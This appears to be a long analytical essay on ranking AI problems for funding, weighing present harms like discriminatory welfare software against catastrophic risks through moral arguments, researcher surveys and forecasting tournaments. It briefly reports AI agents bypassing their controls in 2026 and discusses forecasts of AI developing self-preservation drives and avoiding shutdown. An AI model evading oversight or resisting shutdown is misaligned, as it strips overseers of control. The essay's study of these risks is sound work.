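Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving 1,000 people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion people. The gamble saves 1,000 times as many people in expectation, but whoever takes it will almost certainly save no one and let the 1,000 die. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it always favours such gambles once the prize is large enough. Greaves and MacAskill regard fanaticism as one of the most plausible ways their own argument could fail.

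One remedy is to ignore any chance below some limit, such as one in a million, but the result would then depend on how many organisations the money came from. The loss-of-control grant in the invented example lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100 million, so it would score zero. A hundred funders with the same rule would each refuse to pay for such a grant, even if their grants together would lower the risk by one in a million.

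Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas found a deeper difficulty with all such remedies, which Greaves and MacAskill summarise. Making a certain benefit very slightly less likely but vastly larger looks like an improvement. Repeating this step often enough leads to an enormous benefit with almost no chance of happening. Anyone who rejects that final gamble but wants consistent preferences has to refuse one of the steps, and at that step no gain, however large, can make up for a tiny loss of probability.

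Fanaticism may be less of a concern for a government than for a private donor. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, spending $1 billion lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by one in 100,000. People wear helmets on a 35-mile bicycle ride to guard against a smaller risk, about one in a million, and nobody thinks them fanatical. But a donor who gives $10,000 lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one in ten billion, and few everyday precautions guard against risks that small.

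Aversion to risk is a different attitude, and its effect depends on what the funder is averse to. Lara Buchak's theory of rational choice lets people give extra weight to bad outcomes. For example, they can square the chance of a better outcome, so that a 50% chance counts as 25%. The table applies this rule separately to each problem in the invented example. One column is for a funder who wants to avoid a bad outcome for the world, and another for a funder who wants to avoid a grant that achieves nothing.

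| Problem | HLY with no risk aversion | Averse to a bad outcome for the world | Averse to a wasted grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Misuse | 5,000 | 9,500 | 0.6 |
| Loss of control | 3,200 | 6,300 | 0.00003 |

Caution can raise or lower the scores of the two catastrophic risks, depending on what a funder worries about. Risk aversion nearly doubles both scores if the funder worries about the world, because the grants work like insurance, but it reduces them almost to zero if the funder worries about waste.

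Greaves and MacAskill hold that risk aversion strengthens their case, which is right if the worry is about what happens to the world. They also deny that a dislike of unknown odds undermines their case, though it might seem to favour bed nets, whose effects researchers have measured. They consider this dislike irrational, but argue that an altruist who has it should mind uncertainty about what happens to the world more than uncertainty about their own contribution. They see no reason to think that work on catastrophic risks makes the world's future more uncertain. This is persuasive for someone whose only aim is to help. Public agencies and charities also have a reason to dislike grants with no visible result, because they have to account for the money, but this has no bearing on how bad the harms are.

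Even caution about how the world turns out doesn't always favour preventing extinction. If someone believes the worst possible outcome is a long future full of suffering, giving that outcome extra weight makes survival less attractive to them. They would put more effort into preventing a permanent dictatorship than extinction.

### Many small harms and one grave harm

The formula adds up small harms without limit. An example from T. M. Scanlon shows why many philosophers object to this. A technician trapped at a television station is receiving painful electric shocks, and the station can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match that millions of people are watching. Most people think the station should free him, however many viewers there are. Alex Voorhoeve (2014) defended adding up only those claims that are serious enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. On this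 view, many broken legs might outweigh a death, but no number of spoiled evenings could.

In the invented example, each victim of discrimination loses about a week of healthy life per year, and each victim of a misuse disaster loses 40 years. If a week is too small a loss to weigh against a death, discrimination doesn't count in the comparison and the catastrophic risks rank first. A concern for individuals then favours catastrophic risks here, which is awkward for anyone who expects it to favour present harms.

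The result reverses if the funder compares what each person stands to gain before anyone knows whom the disaster will kill. Johann Frick (2015) defended this way of judging risks. The loss-of-control grant lowers each person's chance of dying by one in 100 million, which is worth about 13 seconds of healthy life. The discrimination grant prevents 20,000 people a year from losing a week each. Even if nobody can tell in advance which of the 2 million victims it will help, each of the 2 million gains almost two hours a year on average. Each victim therefore has a much stronger claim to the discrimination grant than any living person has to the loss-of-control grant.

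This view most favors identified victims. A team that audits welfare software can find a woman who lost her benefits, and restoring them is certain to help her. A safety test saves a statistical victim, an unidentified person who would otherwise have died. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, argues that someone's position on adding up different people's claims has important implications for whether the far future should be a global priority.

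Greaves and MacAskill object that looking at individual prospects would also rule out duties that at least some people seem to have. A British volunteer in the Second World War improved any particular person's prospects by a negligible amount, and so does a voter or someone who cuts their emissions. A simpler problem arises when a small risk is spread over many people. A chemical that gives everyone in the world a one-in-a-million chance of dying will kill about 8,000 people. If each person's claim is only as strong as a one-in-a-million risk, a modest inconvenience to one factory owner could outweigh all of these claims.

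This objection shows that 8,000 statistical deaths must count for a great deal, but not that they count exactly as much as the deaths of 8,000 people whom rescuers could name. Greaves and MacAskill admit that none of their examples involves abandoning many identified people to die. A funder could reasonably give identified victims a somewhat higher weight. In the invented example, a weight of just over 1.25 would put discrimination first, but in the table for 100 trillion future lives, discrimination would still rank far behind.

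Giving extra weight to identifiable victims would favour those particular people more than present harms as a class. Many victims of fraud and discrimination never find out what happened to them, and a programme that prevents future scams, like a safety test, helps people who can't be identified in advance.

### Injustice and the worst off

Many people believe that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. On this view, a week of healthy life for a poor applicant wrongly refused welfare counts for more than the same week for a comfortable professional. In the invented example, even mild priority for the worse off could therefore rank discrimination first.

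Greaves and MacAskill argue that priority for the worse off also strengthens the case for preventing catastrophes. Someone who dies at 40 in an engineered pandemic has had a shorter life than most people who suffer discrimination, and may have been poor as well. The ranking therefore depends on whether the funder considers how badly off people are before the harm, which favours groups who are already poor or excluded, or after it, which favours whoever the harm leaves worst off, including the many people a catastrophe would kill. Priority for the worse off gives less support to the argument from future lives. Bostrom expects those lives to be considerably better than the average life today, so adding one would have less priority than helping someone who is badly off now.

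Giving priority to the worse off still treats a wrongful refusal of benefits as lost welfare. Critics of discrimination usually also mean that the welfare office has treated the applicant unfairly, and she would have a complaint even if a relative had covered the missing money. A funder can account for this unfairness by giving the harm more weight. But a duty to repair a wrong doesn't work quite like a weight, because it falls on whoever did the wrong. Thorstad lists such reparative duties among the considerations that might take precedence over helping the far future.

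Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres extend the argument about justice in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). TESCREAL refers to a group of related movements, including effective altruism and longtermism. They trace the ideals behind the race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that could do almost anything a person can) to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. They argue that the race has produced systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" and of benefiting humanity helps companies avoid accountability. They also argue that nobody can properly test a system whose purpose is undefined, and they want researchers to build tools for specific tasks instead.

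An argument with a disreputable history can still be sound, and Shulman and Thornley make the case for preventing catastrophes without valuing future people at all. An AI catastrophe would also kill the marginalised people whom Gebru and Torres want to protect. Their claim about power is more relevant to a ranking. If the companies that warn of catastrophe also build the dangerous systems and help decide which problems count as safety, a funder has reason to ask who benefits from the weights. Gebru and Torres propose building only narrow, testable tools, which would probably reduce both discrimination and the risk of losing control, so their remedy doesn't fit the usual division between present harms and catastrophic risks.

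Cost-benefit analysis also raises a question of justice. American agencies base the value of a life on what Americans will pay to avoid small risks, or on the extra wages they accept for dangerous work. Shulman and Thornley's main calculation gives no weight to deaths in other countries, though they say that foreign lives matter morally and that counting them would strengthen the case for the spending. But if a funder valued each life by what that person could pay, a catastrophe that mainly killed poor people would look cheaper than one that mainly killed rich people. Greaves and MacAskill avoid this problem by counting lives instead of dollars.

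Duties of repair may have little force for the foundation with money for one project, because it did not write the welfare software or refuse anyone. The welfare office refused the applicants, so it owes them a correction even if the same money would save more lives in AI safety research. The two organisations could therefore be right to rank the audit differently even if they agreed on every probability and every weight.

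## What researchers say when asked which AI problems matter most

Which AI risks researchers seem to prioritize depends heavily on the question they are asked. A team at University College London (UCL) asked more than 4,000 researchers what one thing worried them most about AI, and only 3% named existential risk (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). In a survey of 111 AI experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (Field, 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*). These results are compatible, because a researcher can think catastrophic risks deserve concern and still worry more about something else.

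Three other surveys asked different questions. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the answers of 2,778 authors in October 2023. AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports the answers of 103 researchers whom the news site Cybernews polled in October 2026. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* gives a full breakdown of 3,718 answers to the UCL survey.

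| Survey | Who answered, and when | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCL (Karanam) | 3,718 AI researchers, probably before mid-April 2025 | What one thing worries you most about AI? (own words) | Malicious use 10.6%, misinformation 8.8%, bias 4.5%, alignment and control 4.0%, existential risk 3.4% |
| Field | 111 AI experts, by January 2025 | Should technical AI researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? (no threshold given) | 78% agree |
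| Grace and colleagues | 1,345 authors, October 2023 | How much concern does each of 11 scenarios deserve over the next 30 years? | "Substantial" or "extreme": false information 86%, manipulation of public opinion 79%, inequality 71% |
| Grace and colleagues | 1,321 authors, October 2023 | How likely is AI to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | Median 5% |
| AI Impacts' next edition (SMARTmania) | 1,489 researchers, December 2024 | How likely is extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment? | Median 10% |
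| Cybernews (Playtech) | 103 researchers, 1–9 October 2026 | What is the biggest risk in the next ten years? | Misuse by people 37.9%, effects on society 28.2%, misalignment 20.4% |

### The one thing that worries researchers most

The UCL researchers answered in their own words. After the team had tried automated methods, Karanam, who did most of the coding, read thousands of answers over a summer and sorted them by hand into 50 categories. She acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories. The largest, malicious use, has about a tenth of the answers.

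The shares add up to about 137%, so the coders must have put many answers in more than one category, although the question asked for one thing. Adding categories together can therefore count the same answer twice. Existential risk ranks 16th with 3.4%, but alignment and control (4.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) are separate categories. Combined, the three would have between 4.0% and 8.4%, depending on how much they overlap. At 8.4%, they would rank fourth, ahead of jobs. Karanam points out that more people worried about controlling advanced AI than about extinction. But merging categories raises the totals for other topics too, and she finds that nearly 25% of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

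Few of the people who mentioned misuse said what they had in mind. None of the 50 categories is specifically about biological weapons, so an answer about an engineered pandemic would presumably count as malicious use, along with worries about ordinary criminals. The top category is therefore weak evidence of whether researchers put present harms or catastrophic risks first.

The researchers answered the survey well before the agent incidents of 2026. Tech Brew (2025) described what appears to be the same survey on 16 April 2025. If so, the fieldwork took place before then. The fieldwork was certainly over by October 2025, when AI Impacts compared its own methods with UCL's.

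Salience, or how readily something comes to mind, strongly influences how people answer an open question that asks for a single worry. For example, a researcher might spend her working days detecting deepfakes, expect them to damage the next election, and think AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction. If asked what worries her most, she may well say misinformation. Yet a 5% chance of killing 8 billion people is 400 million deaths in expectation, and on reflection she might want that to count for more than a damaged election. Saeri and colleagues suggested salience as one reason their panel's "top three concerns" differed from its severity ratings.

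The format also records only each respondent's first choice. If every other respondent had considered existential risk the second most worrying problem, existential risk would still have a 3.4% share. The shares are also a poor guide to how much weight each problem deserves. Hype about AI got 5.1%, more than bias or existential risk, and fraud got 0.9%. Few funders would conclude that hype deserves more money than discrimination, or that fraud hardly matters. The gap between bias and existential risk is about 40 people out of 3,718.

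O'Donovan and colleagues write that only 3% of researchers "prioritise" existential risks. They conclude that policymakers and researchers should work together on risks that already concern the public rather than speculate about future ones. The survey supports the more limited conclusion that extinction is not what most AI researchers think of first, which usefully corrects the impression given by a few famous voices. But it doesn't establish how much money or attention preventing extinction should get. Karanam herself values the answers as evidence of current perceptions, not as predictions.

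Journalists at Axios regularly ask AI leaders in private which AI risk worries them most, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that almost all of them name a deadly pathogen that spreads too widely and quickly to stop. Axios calls this scenario plausible rather than likely, and the report is anecdotal because it doesn't give the number of people asked. Still, the answers differ sharply from those to a similar question in the UCL survey, where no topic got more than 11%. The subject may come to mind so easily because leaders of AI companies hear a great deal about biological weapons.

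### Who agrees that catastrophic risks deserve concern

Field asked people to rate their agreement with nine statements, so nobody had to choose between problems. The statement about catastrophic risks did not define "catastrophic". One respondent commented that it is a misconception that catastrophic risk comes from rogue AI, and said the risk comes from slow harms that add up, such as fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons. A funder of research on present harms might share this respondent's priorities.

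Agreement was high in every group. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers averaged 4.71, academics 3.95 and people in industry 3.71. Overall, 77% of respondents agreed according to the results section, or 78% according to the abstract. But 43% also agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, because someone who thinks the risk is 2% when others put it at 20% can call it overstated and still want researchers to work on it.

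Field finds that the experts' beliefs form two clusters. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that the risks are overstated, and they tend to want artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner. People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent expect advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation, and they give safety research a higher priority. Safety researchers averaged 1.57 on the statement that the risks are overstated, and people in industry averaged 3.57, but only about ten safety researchers and 18 people in industry were included.

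Whether people can always switch off a misbehaving AI system is at least partly a factual question. The experts answered it before OpenAI's agents bypassed their controls in 2026. That episode gives some support to both sides, because OpenAI was slow to notice what the agents were doing but did stop them.

Field also asked how well people knew certain concepts from safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Another was scalable oversight, or methods for supervising systems more capable than people. Among those who knew scalable oversight fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI systems off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

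The evidence for this explanation is fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated is −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Familiarity made practically no difference to whether people agreed that researchers should be concerned, as 78% did. Its correlations with that answer range from −0.06 to 0.09 across the three safety concepts that Field plots.

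Causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read the safety literature. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from an AI safety fellowship that Field took part in, and they were both familiar with the ideas and concerned. People who knew more about Markov random fields, a specialised topic in machine learning, were more likely to think AGI too far away to be worth worrying about. A sceptic could use that correlation (0.28, slightly stronger than the one for instrumental convergence) to argue that worried people don't understand machine learning, but that conclusion would be just as hasty.

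In a small experiment, Field had each respondent read one of four short texts, three warning about advanced technology and one an ordinary news article, and then rate the statements again. Opinions hardly changed, and Field found no statistically significant difference between the texts. Five minutes of reading doesn't make someone familiar with a subject, and only 87 people got past this part of the survey. Still, if ignorance of the arguments were the main obstacle, one might expect a clear summary of them to have had some effect.

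### Deepfakes and extinction in one survey

Grace and colleagues asked about present harms and catastrophic risks in one survey, which makes the two easier to compare. They wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI research venues, and put most questions to random subsets of those who replied.

False information, such as deepfakes, caused the most concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion. Next were dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. 73% of respondents considered each of these two scenarios worthy of substantial or extreme concern. In the published chart, which sorts the 11 scenarios by level of concern, bias comes sixth and a powerful AI system that causes a catastrophe because its goals were set wrong comes seventh. More than 30% of respondents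 considered even the lowest-ranked scenario worthy of substantial or extreme concern.

Grace and colleagues point out that a scenario may cause concern because it is especially likely, especially disastrous, or both, and that their results can't separate these reasons. This order is therefore compatible with a median extinction estimate of 5%. Researchers could see deepfakes spreading in 2023, so they had little doubt about the probability of that scenario. The concern scale, like the IAPS and Delphi scales, also had a top level with no upper limit, so extinction could not be rated above a lesser harm that reached the same level.

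The survey also asked about an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Of those who answered, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Yet they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. People who share the combined forecast that machines will not outperform humans at every task until 2047 may reasonably think the work can wait. So someone can rate loss of control as very important and still fund the benefit audit first.

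Of 1,329 respondents, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. The survey defined this as research aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI, and gave examples. Half of the respondents also saw an example about bias, which made no difference to their answers. The 70% figure therefore doesn't show support for work on catastrophic risks in particular.

In the December 2024 edition, the median estimate for extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment was 10% and the mean was 18%. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the respondents' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". In 2023 the median was 5%, but the mean was already 16.2% on the most general version of the question. Most people answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few change their minds. About a tenth of the people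 AI Impacts contacted took part, down from 15%, which makes small changes even harder to interpret. SMARTmania reports only the extinction answers, so its report doesn't show whether concern about deepfakes or inequality also changed.

### How much the wording matters

In 2023, AI Impacts tested its wording by giving each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. The share who put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more was 47% when the question was about AI advances in general, 41% when it added "within the next 100 years", and 51% when it was about humans being unable to control advanced AI.

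Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, because it is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. People may have given it a higher probability because a specific cause is easier to imagine. But the difference could also be due to chance. Of the 1,321 people asked about AI in general, 47% gave at least a 10% chance of extinction, compared with 51% of the 661 people asked about losing control. The medians, 5% and 10%, exaggerate this difference because 47% is just under half of the respondents and 51% is just over.

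Wording had a much larger effect on forecasts of when AI would overtake people. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2047, but when asked about every occupation instead, they gave a date of 2116. Since an occupation consists of tasks, these are nearly the same event, and Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the dates are about 70 years apart.

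Examples and number formats can affect answers even more. AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions a 2023 experiment in which researchers told people about some unlikely events, such as a one-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for the chance of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were almost a million times lower than those to the usual question. AI Impacts doubts that its own respondents meant such tiny numbers, since someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% would probably enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. That reply is sensible for AI researchers, who are used to percentages, but the experiment is still a good reason not to treat the 5% as a measurement in a formula.

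The threshold in a question has a similar effect. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) surveyed people who work on language technology and found that 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century on the level of all-out nuclear war. The paper suggests that this figure understates how many respondents were seriously concerned about harm from AI. Someone who expects a disaster that kills a million people could disagree with the statement about nuclear war and agree with Field's. The two surveys also reached different people, one before ChatGPT's release and the other after, so wording explains only part of the difference between 36% and 78%.

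Similar wording does not make two surveys comparable if their respondents differ. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on AI existential risk, using an adapted version of AI Impacts' general extinction question. Before the event, the median answer was already between 40% and 60%. People who are already worried are more likely to attend such an event. The Harvard survey also offered ranges instead of a blank space, added a remark containing the word "unimpeded" to the question, and took place more than two years after AI Impacts' survey.

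### The objection to the framing

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to the 2023 survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many were written from the perspective of people who expect AI to cause doom. For some, respondents had to assume that somebody will eventually build machines that outperform humans at every task. He points out that not every AI researcher takes this for granted, and argues that almost any answer to such a question could support alarming conclusions.

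Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey but regretted it, because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen. He thinks such vague ideas distract people from urgent problems that already exist. Other critics noted that AI Impacts had received money from organisations linked to effective altruism.

Grace told Scientific American that it is important to know whether AI researchers consider existential risk a real concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. AI Impacts replies in more detail that the invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. Half of the respondents rated everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey had mentioned extinction. About 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, so few people quit when they saw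 the extinction questions. Among people who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median estimate was still 5%.

These replies answer well the suspicion that worried researchers were overrepresented in the survey. They also weaken part of Dietterich's objection. The question about the overall impact of advanced AI told respondents to assume that it will exist, but the three versions of the extinction question did not, and their medians were at least as high. Including a mechanism, as Van Erven requested, might not have made the answers more cautious either, because the version that named a cause, human inability to control AI, produced the highest estimates.

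The reply about everyday risks is a less convincing defence of the extinction figures. Every extinction question has to mention extinction, which may itself make people take it more seriously. The UCL survey left the subject open, and about one person in 30 brought up extinction. But it asked about worry, not probability, so we can't use it to estimate what the 5% would be without the prompt.

AI Impacts concedes that it is unclear how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction and how much to other terrible outcomes, and it thinks the share for extinction may be low. It adds that AI researchers often seem more concerned about other issues. Its view here is close to Karanam's, and headlines about a 5% chance of wiping out humanity are misleading.

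Margaret Mitchell, the "Stochastic Parrots" co-author who had objected to the 2023 open letter, criticised AI Impacts' choice of venues, which left out the main conferences on AI ethics and fairness. Researchers who publish there would probably have expressed more concern about bias. Mitchell also ignored her own invitation, and suspects that people with less email, often junior researchers, are more likely to respond. AI Impacts, in turn, criticises the UCL survey for its low response rate, for not making clear how it selected researchers, and for apparently excluding 20% of the completed questionnaires. AI Impacts is a competitor and not a neutral judge, but all three surveys had low response rates. At least 85% of the people AI Impacts invited did not respond, compared with about 90% for Field and 96% for UCL.

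Dietterich doubts that most respondents analyze the risks carefully, and wants funders to pay for research that assesses each risk. AI Impacts agrees that the forecasts are unreliable and should prompt more serious study. It still defends asking for them, because policy always depends on somebody's guess about the future, and it thinks the guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than those of whoever is making the decision.

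### Disagreement between people and between questions

The Cybernews poll asked the same researchers, in the same week, to name the biggest AI risk and to rate how plausible a particular risk was, so it shows the effect of the question more clearly than comparing two surveys would. Only 20.4% called misalignment the biggest risk of the next ten years. But 63.7% found it very plausible (30.4%) or somewhat plausible (33.3%) that an AI system able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. A report on these researchers' views could truthfully cite either result.

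The number of possible answers also affects the percentages. In the UCL survey, alignment and existential risk together account for at most 7.4% of answers, compared with 20.4% for misalignment in the Cybernews poll. Researchers may have become more worried after the events of 2026, but Cybernews also appears to have offered only a few broad answers, while the UCL team sorted free-text responses into 50 categories.

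The order of concerns varies less between the surveys than the percentages do. In both, more people named misuse than misalignment, and in the AI Impacts survey dangerous groups with powerful tools ranked above an AI system with the wrong goals. A funder can be fairly confident that many AI researchers worry more about people misusing AI than about what AI will do by itself. But the funder can't tell from this whether to put present harms first, because Cybernews' examples of misuse ranged from disinformation to biological weapons. The poll is also small: 39 people chose misuse, 29 chose effects on society such as the concentration of power, and 21 chose misalignment.

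Some of the disagreement remains when everyone answers the same question. In AI Impacts' October 2023 survey, 38% of respondents put the chance of extremely bad outcomes from advanced AI, such as extinction, at 10% or more, while 42% put it below 5%. When asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current pace and 39% a faster one. In the Cybernews poll, 39.2% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, 15.7% wanted to suspend it temporarily and 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace. Respondents may, however, have interpreted the same wording differently.

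The most useful survey for the foundation with money for one project would include separate questions, answered by the same people, about each factor in the scoring formula, including how many wrongful refusals of benefits are as bad as one death. The UCL, Field, AI Impacts and Cybernews surveys didn't include that comparison, so the foundation can't take its weights from any of them.

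## How much of the disagreement better forecasts could settle

Better forecasts might settle much of the disagreement over how to rank AI problems, because many people who put present harms first also think a catastrophe is very unlikely. Differences in how much weight people give to present harms and catastrophic risks may therefore matter less to the dispute than they seem to. Those differences can still lead two funders who agree on every fact to rank the problems differently.

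### The case that the dispute is about facts

The Effective Altruism Forum essay *red teaming existential risk from ai* argues that attention to existential risk distracts from observable present harms, and that readers should dismiss long-range forecasts made with little confidence. Because this objection is about evidence, someone who accepts it may still think extinction would be far worse than fraud, and would have reason to change their ranking if the forecasts became reliable. Field's survey of AI experts also suggests that forecasts affect priorities, since those who expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation gave safety research a higher priority.

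The foundation's choice can depend heavily on the probability of disaster. Its deception tests prevent 10 deaths in expectation, so they tie with the benefit audit if one death is as bad as 180 wrongful refusals. If the disaster were 100 times as likely and the tests removed the same share of the risk, they would prevent 1,000 deaths in expectation. The break-even point would fall to 1.8 refusals per death, and hardly anyone would choose the audit. If the disaster were 100 times less likely, the break-even point would rise to 18,000 refusals per death, and many people would choose the audit.

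Informed people's estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ by a factor of more than 100. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, has twice brought such people together to find out why they disagree.

### Four months of argument between experts and superforecasters

The institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to two years. They explained their forecasts, read each other's reasons and could then revise their numbers. The organisers paid bonuses for persuasive arguments and for accurate predictions of what other participants would say.

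The table shows the median forecasts for the period up to 2100. A catastrophe here means roughly 800 million deaths or more.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% (AI experts only) | 0.38% |

The AI experts also disagreed among themselves. A quarter of them put the chance of extinction from AI at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Those figures differ by a factor of 48, while the medians of the two groups differ by a factor of only eight.

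Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) consider this puzzling if people were carefully weighing clues about the distant future, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to embarrass them soon. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. This evidence concerns only one side of the disagreement, though, and the superforecasters hardly changed their views either.

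Several participants blamed the format in comments on the announcement. They had argued in written threads, in teams of about a dozen people with mostly anonymous usernames, and one recalled waiting more than a week for replies. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts were also an unusual group, since 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Their 3% forecast is therefore not a reliable estimate of what AI experts in general believe.

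By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that both groups underestimated progress in AI. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Both groups also overestimated progress in green technology. The institute gives two examples, the price of green hydrogen and the amount of carbon dioxide captured from the air, and the experts were further off on both.

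The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Accuracy also had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risk, so the results don't show whose extinction forecast to trust. Someone who now expects faster progress in AI has some reason to worry sooner, but people may still be able to control a system that can win a mathematics medal. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

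### The search for a question that would change minds

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again, using a format called adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It brought together eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, and eleven "concerned" experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the funder, and others in the effective altruism community had recommended the concerned experts. The two groups held discussions in writing and on video calls over eight weeks. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

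The sceptics and the concerned group forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined this as extinction or a collapse that leaves fewer than a million people alive, or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the remaining gap.

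The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their estimates. In an example from the institute, a sceptic puts the risk at 1% and gives some event a 20% chance. Her estimate would rise to about 3.4% if the event happened and fall to about 0.4% if it didn't. The best crux for bringing the sides together was whether the evaluators now called METR would find that AI systems could operate by themselves, including avoiding shutdown outside a controlled environment. For the median pair of participants, learning the answer would close about 5% of the gap on average, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

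Given this result, most of the disagreement would probably remain even if everyone learned the answer to METR's question tomorrow. It comes from more basic differences, such as how far to trust an argument with many theoretical steps. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the fact that many large animals died out on most continents after humans arrived. Both are beliefs about facts, but no event before 2030 is likely to settle which is the better guide.

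The sceptics and the concerned group differed by a factor of more than 160 on the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. They came much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of outcomes, including extinction, a halving of the population and very low well-being. The sceptics gave such severe harm a 30% chance, and the concerned group gave it 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI would do severe harm and whether anyone would survive it.

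Some sceptics also wanted much the same response as their opponents. One thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy as a 25% chance, because both were far too high. Moving the forecast from one figure to the other would therefore not change the policy that participant wanted.

The institute chose people for their views on the probability of catastrophe. It did not recruit opponents who put discrimination or fraud first, and most of the sceptics were forecasters. The two studies therefore show how hard one factual disagreement is to resolve, but not how much of the wider dispute about priorities it explains.

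### Whether extinction probabilities can guide policy

A government might do better to ignore the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI if nobody can establish it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue for this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* by examining three ways of justifying a forecast.

One basis for a forecast is past experience. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but no past event resembles extinction caused by AI. Forecasters have compared it to animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't infer from either whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

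Forecasts of rare catastrophes can also rest on theory. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and know how frequency falls as size rises, so they can estimate how often an impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe will occur. AI risk depends on technology and governance, for which nobody has comparable equations.

The remaining basis for a forecast is personal judgement, which people might trust if the forecaster had been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor show why a track record doesn't help with very small probabilities. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never reports less than 1%. An evaluator would need about 100 million forecasts to have a 95% chance of seeing the better forecaster score higher under a common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. The first rule also gives an infinite penalty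 for assigning zero probability to something that then happens, so a forecaster who is unsure has a reason to report a higher number.

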